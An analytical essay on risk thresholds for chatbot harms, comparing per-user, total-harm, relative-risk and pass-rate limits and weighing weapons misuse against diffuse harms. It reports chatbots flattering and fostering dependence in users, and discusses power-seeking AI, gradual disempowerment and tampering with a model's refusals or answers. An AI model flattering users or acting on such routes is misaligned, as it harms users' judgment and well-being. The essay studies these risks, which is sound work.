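Suppose a chatbot adds 1 in 10,000 to each user's yearly risk of some serious harm. With 10 million users it causes 1,000 extra cases a year, and with a billion users it causes 100,000. The model is the same in both cases, so tests of its abilities would give the same scores.

A capability threshold suits the risk that a model will give a weapon-maker the help they lack. No level of capability can mark the point at which aggregate harm from ordinary use becomes serious, because that harm also depends on how much people use the model, which can grow while the model stays the same. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the number at more than a billion in September 2026. If each user's yearly risk of harm had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the number of cases a year would have risen from 50,000 to more than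 100,000. Even a safer model can do more harm in total. If an update cuts each user's risk by 10% and attracts 20% more users, the number of cases rises by 8%.

Risk managers in other fields use at least four kinds of threshold. The table applies them to the chatbot above, assuming that 5 in 10,000 people a year suffer the same harm without it and that the chatbot passes 96% of its safety tests. The cap of 10,000 cases is invented, and the other limits come from the fields discussed below.

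| Kind of threshold | Formula | Limit | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on risk per user | *r* ≤ *L* | 1 in 10,000 a year | Just passes | Just passes |
| Cap on total expected harm | *N* × *r* ≤ *H* | 10,000 cases a year | Passes (1,000) | Fails (100,000) |
| Limit on worsening | (*b* + *r*) / *b* < *K* | 1.3 times the baseline | Passes (1.2) | Passes (1.2) |
| Required pass rate | tests passed / tests run ≥ *P* | 95% | Passes (96%) | Passes (96%) |

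Here *r* is the excess risk per user per year, *b* the baseline risk and *N* the number of users. Someone has to choose *L*, *H*, *K* and *P*. Only the result for the cap on total harm can change as the chatbot gains users.

### A cap on each person's risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A risk above the upper boundary is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for further measures to reduce it. A risk between the two is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

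According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE defined these regions for nuclear power stations in 1992. It later extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. A chatbot that added 1 in 10,000 to each user's yearly risk of death would be at the limit of what HSE tolerates.

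A cap of this kind protects each person, however few others share the risk, and a developer can apply it without predicting how many people will use its product. But HSE mostly deals with factories and power stations. A plant that exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million risk of death each year would be expected to cause one death a century. A chatbot that exposes a billion users to the same "broadly acceptable" risk would be expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year.

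An average can also hide a much higher risk to some users. In the earlier example of a million users, the average risk of serious harm was about 1 in 17,000, which is below a cap of 1 in 10,000, but the risk to people in crisis was ten times the cap. The developer would have to apply the cap to that group separately.

HSE's boundaries are also for the risk of death. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be far too strict for milder harms, such as the pattern that Kirk and colleagues found in one additional person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot, so each kind of harm would need its own limit.

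### A cap on the total

If total expected harm, *N* × *r*, may not exceed a cap *H*, the permitted risk per user is *H*/*N*. With a cap of 10,000 cases a year, a chatbot with 10 million users may add up to 1 in 1,000 to each user's annual risk. With a billion users it may add only 1 in 100,000, so its developer would have to cut the added risk per user 100-fold as the number of users grew.

HSE's closest equivalent covers *societal risk*, the risk that one accident kills many people. HSE suggests treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, point out that HSE sets clear boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk. That guidance also covers only single events. It would not apply to a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate deaths every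 year, even though an accident that killed exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years would cause an average of one death per century.

A cap on the total is also easy to get around. If ten companies each have 100 million users and each chatbot adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per user, each company causes 10,000 cases and stays within the cap, but together they cause 100,000. A regulator would have to set one cap for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, as governments do with pollution permits. The cap also leaves out benefits, which normally grow with the number of users too.

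Radiation safety experts have argued for decades about whether to add up tiny risks across huge populations. The *collective dose* is the sum of the doses everyone in a group receives. Suppose a billion people each receive one microsievert, roughly what natural background radiation gives a person in four hours. The collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. At the usual rough estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, that would mean 50 deaths.

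*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* warn against this calculation. The 5% estimate comes mainly from people who received much larger doses, and nobody knows whether it holds for a millionth of a sievert. The commission (ICRP), whose advice most national radiation rules follow, accepts collective dose for comparing protective measures, such as two ways of organizing a repair in a reactor, but advises against using it to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses. Some members of the radiation protection committee at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had already called sums of very small doses over very large populations "somewhat problematic".

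The warning is about where the estimate of individual risk comes from, since multiplying a correct estimate by the number of users is sound. If a large trial of ordinary users found an excess risk of 1 in 10,000, an assessor could reasonably multiply it by a billion users. Extrapolating from heavy users is less safe. Suppose a million people talk to a chatbot for 100 minutes a day, and researchers find that their excess risk is 1 in 1,000, which amounts to 1,000 cases. If risk is proportional to time, people who use the chatbot for one minute a day have an excess risk of 1 in 100,000, and 900 million of them account for another 9,000 cases. Nine-tenths of the estimated harm then falls on people whom nobody has studied. If there is no excess risk below, say, 30 minutes a day, none of those 9,000 cases would occur.

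Leaving out light users would also be a mistake, because a small risk to many people can be real, as Rose showed for disease. An honest estimate in this example would be between 1,000 and 10,000 cases, so a cap of 5,000 could not settle whether to allow the product.

### A limit on getting worse

In 2007, a combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. The drug lowered blood sugar, but people with type 2 diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease and may take such drugs for decades. Regulators faced a problem much like the one chatbots pose, because a useful product with many users might be making a common harm more common.

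In December 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance for all new drugs for type 2 diabetes, whether or not earlier tests had raised any concern. The FDA (2018) later reviewed the results for its outside advisers. The guidance is based on the *risk ratio*, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients who take the drug, divided by the rate among patients who don't. Companies also calculate a 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true ratio. What mattered to the FDA was mainly the upper end:

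- at 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval;
- between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards, to show that the upper end was below 1.3;
- below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

The next table shows how this works, using invented results from trials with two groups of equal size.

| Cases with the drug | Cases without | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Outcome |
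|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.54 to 1.86 | More data needed before approval |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.43 | Approval possible, then another trial |
| 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.17 | No further trial |
| 300 | 200 | 1.50 | 1.25 to 1.79 | Below 1.8, but still a concern |

In the first trial, the drug looks safe, but there are too few cases to rule out a large increase in risk. The guidance thus puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot pass by running a small trial and finding no increase. The last trial is close to an example in the guidance, which warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval were below 1.8.

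This standard changed the evidence companies had to collect. Before it, the FDA had data on 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events, respectively. The saxagliptin trial had 16,492 participants and followed them for a median of 2.1 years.

By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials. None had found an excess of cardiovascular events, and some had found a reduction. In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement in a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Its advisers had wanted the need for trials after approval to depend on warning signs about each drug, not on one rule for all drugs. The draft dropped the limits of 1.8 and 1.3 and instead called for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials before approval, with at least 1,500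 patients taking the drug for a year or more and at least 500 for two years or more. It also called for at least 1,200 patients who were over 65 or had kidney or cardiovascular disease.

The FDA relaxed its rule after eight large trials, but developers have not yet published a chatbot trial of comparable size. The trial by Fang and colleagues followed 981 participants for 28 days, or about 75 person-years, which is less than 2% of the exposure the FDA now proposes for a drug that most people will never take.

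A limit on worsening protects people only from the outcomes it counts. In the saxagliptin trial, more patients taking the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, which was not part of the main outcome. Another drug's trials found more amputations. A chatbot could similarly pass a limit for suicide attempts while making its users more dependent. A ratio also doesn't show how many more people are affected. Among a billion users, a 30% increase in a condition that affects 1 in 1,000 people a year means 300,000 more cases a year, while the same increase in a condition that affects 1 in a million means 300. If a company always compares its model with the previous one, risk can also creep up even though each model stays within the limit.

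One advantage of ratios is that assessors can use them to set limits on harms that have no individual victims. For instance, an assessor could require that the chance of two randomly chosen people holding different opinions stay above 90% of its earlier level. In the example of advice about a friend, a fall from 70% to 60% would break that limit, even though nobody could count the people harmed.

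### What a trial can detect

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people suffer some harm each year without a chatbot and 1.3 in 1,000 with it. To detect the difference, researchers need about 200,000 people in each group. That assumes they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The usual formula for the size of each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

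where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks and 7.85 comes from the choice of 5% and 80%. The number rises steeply as the harm gets rarer or the increase gets smaller.

| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.65 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 2 million |

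A trial with 20,000 people in each group would be far larger than any published trial on chatbots and well-being. For the harm in the second row, the expected result would be 20 cases in one group and 26 in the other, and the trial would have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference. Every trial an independent laboratory could afford might therefore find no significant harm from a chatbot that causes 300,000 extra cases a year among a billion users.

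Checking a limit on how much a risk may worsen also takes a lot of data. The maker of semaglutide planned to run one trial until at least 122 patients had had a cardiovascular event. A standard formula gives that number for a 90% chance of showing that the drug multiplies the rate of these events by less than 1.8, if the drug is harmless. For a limit of 1.3, the formula gives 611 events. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, seeing that many would take about 611,000 person-years of follow-up.

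The FDA reduced the cost by telling companies to include high-risk patients, who have more events. Researchers could similarly recruit users with a history of depression and randomly assign half of them to a version that the researchers expect to be safer.

A company with a billion users could easily find 400,000 participants, which is 0.04% of them. But it sees conversations, not hospital admissions or lost friendships, so it would need participants' consent to follow them up or consult their medical records. It would also have to keep its product the same throughout the trial, as the saxagliptin tablet was. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October.

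The FDA's original guidance suggests a way to combine the caps with the evidence. The FDA accepted an upper end of 1.8 before a drug reached the public and asked for 1.3 once many people were taking it. A developer could likewise release a chatbot to 10 million people on limited evidence, but then have to use data from that group to show a lower risk before expanding to 100 million. This would work best for harms that appear within months, because a loss of skills over ten years would not show up in time.

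### A pass rate before release

Before release, a new model has no user outcomes to count, so assessors can only test its replies and require a certain share to be acceptable. Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, does this for products that children use. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis in its "Red Lines", which include suicide, disordered eating and beliefs that reflect impaired reality. The organization says it puts vigilance ahead of precision because missing a crisis can be fatal.

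Whether 95% is enough depends on how many users are in crisis. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a chatbot with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million a week who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each disclosed it once and the chatbot missed 5% of these disclosures, it would miss 75,000 people a week. To miss no more than 1,000, it would need a pass rate of about 99.93%. Common Sense Media recognizes that a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm an enormous number of young people when millions use it. Its raters account for this, without a formula, when they judge how likely and how serious each harm is.

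A test needs a great many prompts to establish a very high pass rate. To be 95% confident that a chatbot's true pass rate is above 95%, a tester needs 59 passes in a row. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 in a row. In August 2026 Transluce published what it called the most expansive independent evaluation of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, or about 650 for each. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 such conversations would have about an even chance of appearing in a variant's 650.

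The result also depends on which prompts the testers choose. Transluce found that newer models had improved significantly at responding to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A pass rate based only on explicit disclosures would not reflect that weakness.

An average score can hide a model's failures on the most dangerous subjects. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (*BMJ Mental Health*, 2026) examined HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published for testing models, and identified 332 about mental health. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of these, suicidal crisis for 4.5%, eating disorders for 1.5% and psychosis for 0.9%. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations and lose less than one percentage point of its mental health score.

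A developer can also pass a test for missed crises by adding a hotline number to every reply, if the test only counts hotline numbers. Common Sense Media found something similar when its testers sent ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for crisis help in its experts' opinion. ChatGPT offered it in 27 replies. Teenagers who see crisis help offered that often may ignore it when they need it, so a pass rate for detecting crises should be paired with a limit on false alarms.

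### The tests in use

OpenAI added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health to its safety reporting in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used them to compare the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, so in effect they measured change from the previous model. OpenAI published the comparison on 27 October, 24 days after releasing the new version. It does not appear to have published a score that future models must reach.

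MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released on 23 September 2026, covers a wider range of conversations. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and did not show how models handle everyday stress or difficult relationships, including quarrels. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries helped build it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

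The points let testers distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones, but a positive total can still hide a serious mistake. A reply that gained 8 points for empathy and 7 for practical advice, and lost 10 for missing an emergency, would still score 5. OpenAI also designed the test, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the replies and published the results, so Diario TI cautions against reading the scores as independent clinical validation. The mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so multiplying a failure rate on the test by the number of users would not give a valid estimate of total harm. OpenAI's researchers report that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency.

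The best-known outside test with a fixed pass mark is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026). Common Sense Media rated the teenage version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had announced on 18 August, an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 distinct mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

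| Share of the 201 prompts to which ChatGPT's reply… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT fell below 95% on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of its replies gave a crisis resource, both before and after the launch. It did not directly help with self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinicians who reviewed its replies judged much of the content sound. A reply that urges a girl to tell her mother today but names no hotline or professional counts as a miss, though it may help her more than a phone number would.

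The comparison with the earlier version is less certain than the shortfall. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not explain the drop in hotline numbers. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. It has no figure for how often a school counsellor or a parent would pass the same test, so nobody knows whether they would reach 95%.

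OpenAI has objected that the testers may not have waited for parental controls to become active, a point it repeated in a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). This objection applies to the missing alerts to parents, but it doesn't explain the results in the table, which depend on what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that Common Sense Media confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the new features had fully launched. OpenAI's foundation partly funds the institute that did the work, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, which would give the institute a reason to be lenient, if anything.

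None of these tests blocks a release. Common Sense Media has no power over OpenAI and published its rating about two months after the launch. It asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests had verified the safeguards, but OpenAI disputed the findings instead. OpenAI can hold back a model because of its own tests, and in 2025 it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to do so, but it has not set a numerical threshold.

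Strictly requiring the 95% standard for release could also do harm. Suppose the chatbot in use passes 77% of the crisis tests and an update would pass 85%. The company could not release the update, and its users would keep the worse version. A developer could avoid this by requiring each update to beat the current version, and requiring 95% only for a new product or a new group of users, because these people could otherwise go on without it. ChatGPT for Teens would be hard to classify, since most of its users already had ChatGPT.

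## Weighing the two kinds of harm

A company that can afford one more safety team has to decide whether the team should work on stopping people from using its chatbot to make weapons or on making the chatbot flatter people less. To compare these, an assessor needs a single scale for both a massacre that will probably never happen and a small loss that millions of people will almost certainly suffer.

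### An expected-value comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. Suppose also that the chatbot's flattering advice leaves each of its 500 million users slightly worse off every year. To compare the two harms, the assessor has to choose a *severity weight*, here the number of these small losses that would be as bad as one death. The attack is the bigger problem if the weight is a million, because the small losses are then as bad as 500 deaths a year, but flattery is the bigger problem if the weight is 100,000, which makes them as bad as 5,000.

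The two harms are equal if one death counts as much as a year of flattery for 500,000 users. If each person killed would have lived another 40 years, that weight makes a year of flattery as bad for a user as losing 42 minutes of life. No study has produced a figure to compare with those 42 minutes.

The ranking also changes with the probability of an attack and the period the assessor considers.

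| Added chance of attack per year | Small losses as bad as one death | Period | Expected deaths from attack | Small losses, as equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 year | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 year | 100 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 10 years, each loss lasting one year | 10,000 | 5,000 |
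| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 10 years, every loss permanent | 10,000 | 27,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 years, flattery fixed after one | 10,000 | 5,000 |

If the losses are permanent, users in the tenth year bear ten years' worth at once, and the total for the decade is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times the first year's loss. If the company fixes the flattery after a year, the small losses stop, but the risk of an attack continues.

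### Whether small harms add up

The table assumes that enough small losses can be as bad as a death, which some philosophers deny.

Small harms can add up within one person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once for each victim, raising that victim's pain by too little to notice. Together, the presses leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that these "harmless torturers" act wrongly because their acts together cause severe harm. A chatbot could similarly harm a dependent user through many replies, none of which changes her noticeably. The company would have even less of an excuse than a torturer, because its product would have produced every reply.

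How to weigh harms spread across many people is more controversial. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He reasoned that one death is less bad than some larger number of people each losing both legs, which is less bad than an even larger number each losing one leg, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than the death.

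Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) uses risk to argue that one death is better than five million people each having a headache for a day. Most people would agree that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Most would also rather five million people ran this risk than all had a headache for a day. People accept similar risks when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Anyone who holds both views has to accept that the one death is better than the headaches.

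Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replied that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The chain from death to headaches is open to question because each harm could be a little milder than the last without the chain ever reaching a headache, just as someone who keeps walking half the remaining distance to a wall never touches it.

T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that people must be able to justify their principles to each person affected, so they should compare complaints one person at a time. In his example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and the station can free him immediately only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thought the station should do so however many people were watching. On this view, the severity weight is infinite,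 because no user's complaint about flattery compares with that of someone killed by a biological weapon.

*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) reproduces Parfit's objection that such a rule can make everyone worse off. Suppose a million people choose, a million times, between one of them living a year longer and all of them living a minute longer. If they always choose the year and it goes to a different person each time, everyone gains one year, whereas if they always choose the minute, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. However, the objection depends on people taking turns, which the victims of an attack can't do.

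Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends a position between Norcross's and Scanlon's, in which the number of people affected matters when weighing a life against other lives, but not when weighing a life against headaches. An assessor who accepted this position could ignore a chatbot's mild flattery when weighing it against a massacre, but would still have to count any suicides the chatbot caused, however rare they were among its users.

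The disagreement matters less when the same people face both harms. In a world of eight billion people, 1,000 expected deaths a year means each person has a 1 in 8 million chance of dying in the attack each year, or about 2.6 minutes of expected life lost. A user can weigh that against how much flattery harms her without adding up other people's losses. People who never use chatbots face the same risk of attack, but flattery harms them much less, so they may reasonably rank the two differently.

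### The case for stopping attackers first

A contagious pathogen can't be recalled after its release, whereas OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days. This difference is part of why OpenAI requires a tracked harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. An attack could also destroy the hospitals, courts and universities that a society needs to find and correct its other mistakes.

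Expected deaths may also come mostly from attacks far worse than any that have happened. The million deaths in the example could be an average. Suppose 90% of attacks would kill 1,000 people, 9% would kill 100,000, and 1% would kill 100 million. The average is about 1.01 million, and the rarest kind of attack accounts for 99% of it. A company that prepared only for a typical attack would ignore nearly all the expected harm. Britain's safety regulator similarly gives special attention to accidents that could kill many people at once.

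However, the result then depends on the least certain number, the share of attacks that would kill 100 million people. If that share is only 0.1%, the average death toll per attack falls to about 110,000, and the attack in the first row of the table causes 110 expected deaths a year, fewer than the 500 equivalent deaths from flattery. The chatbot's contribution is also uncertain, because the trial with novices gave imprecise results and used models from mid-2025.

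### The case for treating slow harm as urgent

Flattery is already happening, while the attack is hypothetical. Slow harms could also weaken a society's ability to correct its mistakes.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that slow harms could even end in an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. She calls a risk *accumulative* if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse, and *decisive* if the catastrophe would come as one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

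In her scenario for 2040, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Then a coordinated cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to organize a joint response.

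Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But the same connections helped countries share vaccines, so they can also aid recovery. She also argues that if such a process is too complex to predict, that is a reason to build better monitoring. That is fair, but nobody can give her scenario a meaningful probability until someone has the data. The scenario also requires an attacker to start the collapse, so it supports working on both kinds of harm more than it supports putting slow harm first.

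*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could harm people without any attacker. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Labor has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and workers spend that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore its citizens. If AI does most of the work, other states could also find it easier to ignore their citizens, even while the economy grows and public services improve.

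Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop this. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits to shape laws and public opinion. Attempts to protect people can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government that pays an income to everyone who has lost a job gains power over them. They also argue that AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from others, and that societies haven't had time to learn the dangers.

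A forum reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that these paths still depend on AI being misaligned, and that AI systems that deliberately seek power are a much greater worry. It argues that people with AI advisers that truly served them could ask whether a policy would take away their influence, and reject it if so. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift even if every system did what its own user asked. An adviser that flatters its users would make the drift harder to stop, because it would tend to approve whatever they already planned to do.

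Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only processes that reinforce the danger. He argues that people interpret new technologies, organize and resist, so society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons to doubt it. Jedlička also thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause major disruption. Moreover, people need a grievance before they resist, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering replies.

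Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other worse, and that the combination could be catastrophic. Much of his argument concerns society's ability to respond. Inequality could turn people against their institutions, and repeated emergencies could exhaust those institutions, as Covid-19 strained Britain's health services. Wealthy people who can buy protection may see little reason to act, and disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what is wrong.

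Bales says he aims only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He sets aside AI's benefits and the ways harms might offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His model is therefore better for identifying dangers than for ranking them.

The evidence on flattery, dependence and homogenized opinion is relevant only to whether people would recognize a problem and agree to act, which is one part of these arguments. Even on that part, nobody has shown that these effects made a society worse at correcting its mistakes.

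### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. It used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

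Weapons and cyberattacks tied with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe if organizations took no additional precautions, and 12% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th in severity, but eighth when the researchers asked all the experts which three risks worried them most.

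Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the study's severity scale may miss something. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but has no category specifically for lost skills or friendships. The researchers acknowledge that its thresholds may be easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual changes.

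The scale also gives little information about the worst attacks, because its "severe" level includes events that kill a few hundred people and events that kill hundreds of thousands. Its "catastrophic" level can mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the 21% can't replace the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier calculation.

The experts may also overestimate the dangers. Some volunteered for the study, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk is to reduce, so the ranking doesn't show where a new safety team would do the most good.

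### When one remedy makes the other problem worse

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise says that much of the work on gradual loss of control is "downstream", in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs.

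For a developer, the two kinds of harm differ mainly in who notices the remedy. If 10,000 of 500 million users are dangerous, a perfect system of refusals and account bans would not affect the other 99.998%, while reducing flattery changes the default behavior that everyone sees.

In practice, safeguards against attackers affect other people too, and can add to aggregate harm:

- A chatbot that refuses to discuss violence may turn away a woman who wants to know whether her husband's threats are serious.
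- Monitoring accounts for attackers may discourage honest users from speaking freely, and Kasirzadeh counts surveillance among the harms that accumulate.
- Restricting the best models to vetted organizations keeps them from attackers but gives those organizations an advantage over everyone else. Power centralization was also among the five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' study.

Remedies for aggregate harm can help attackers. Publishing many different models for anyone to download might preserve variety of opinion, but someone trying to build a weapon could download one and modify it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer could not cut off that person's access by closing an account. Training a model to leave decisions to its users could make them less dependent on it, but the model might then be slower to challenge a user who has decided to hurt someone.

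A company can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping its restrictions narrow. It can refuse detailed help with a pathogen while discussing family violence freely. It can train the chatbot to ask about the other person's side of a quarrel without limiting the chatbot's knowledge or the user's freedom to decide.

### Mixed cases

Some harm requires both an agreeable chatbot and a person who intends violence. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about a colleague, and for months it agrees that the colleague is persecuting him. He then asks how to find the colleague's home address. He began as a sincere user and became an attacker, and the chatbot may have contributed to the change.

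Standard threat models tend to miss cases in which ordinary AI use contributes to a person's malicious intent, because they usually take the attacker's intention as given and test how much the model helps carry it out. Studies of ordinary use can also miss these cases, since they may leave out users with malicious intent, as Anthropic's did. The murder-suicide and the mass shooting that reporters have linked to long ChatGPT conversations may be such cases, but nobody has established what part the chatbot played.

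The weapon-maker example shows how the two harms can multiply. The model tripled an attempt's chance of success, which raised the expected harm from 100 deaths a year to 300. If the model only encouraged people, so that twice as many tried, expected deaths would rise to 200. If it did both, they would rise to 600. Separately, the two effects add 200 and 100 deaths a year, but together they add 500. This is the kind of interaction Bales describes, and a team that studied only technical help or only flattery would underestimate the combined harm.

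Refusing the man's last question would help, but he could find the address elsewhere, and by then he may be convinced that he is the victim. A developer would also have to test how its chatbot responds, over many conversations, to a user's growing hostility towards a particular person, including before the user asks for anything dangerous.

An attacker can also exploit people's dependence on AI. If millions of people take advice from one chatbot, someone who secretly alters its answers can influence all of them at once. Stronger security would make the alteration harder, and people who also consulted friends or other sources would be more likely to notice it.
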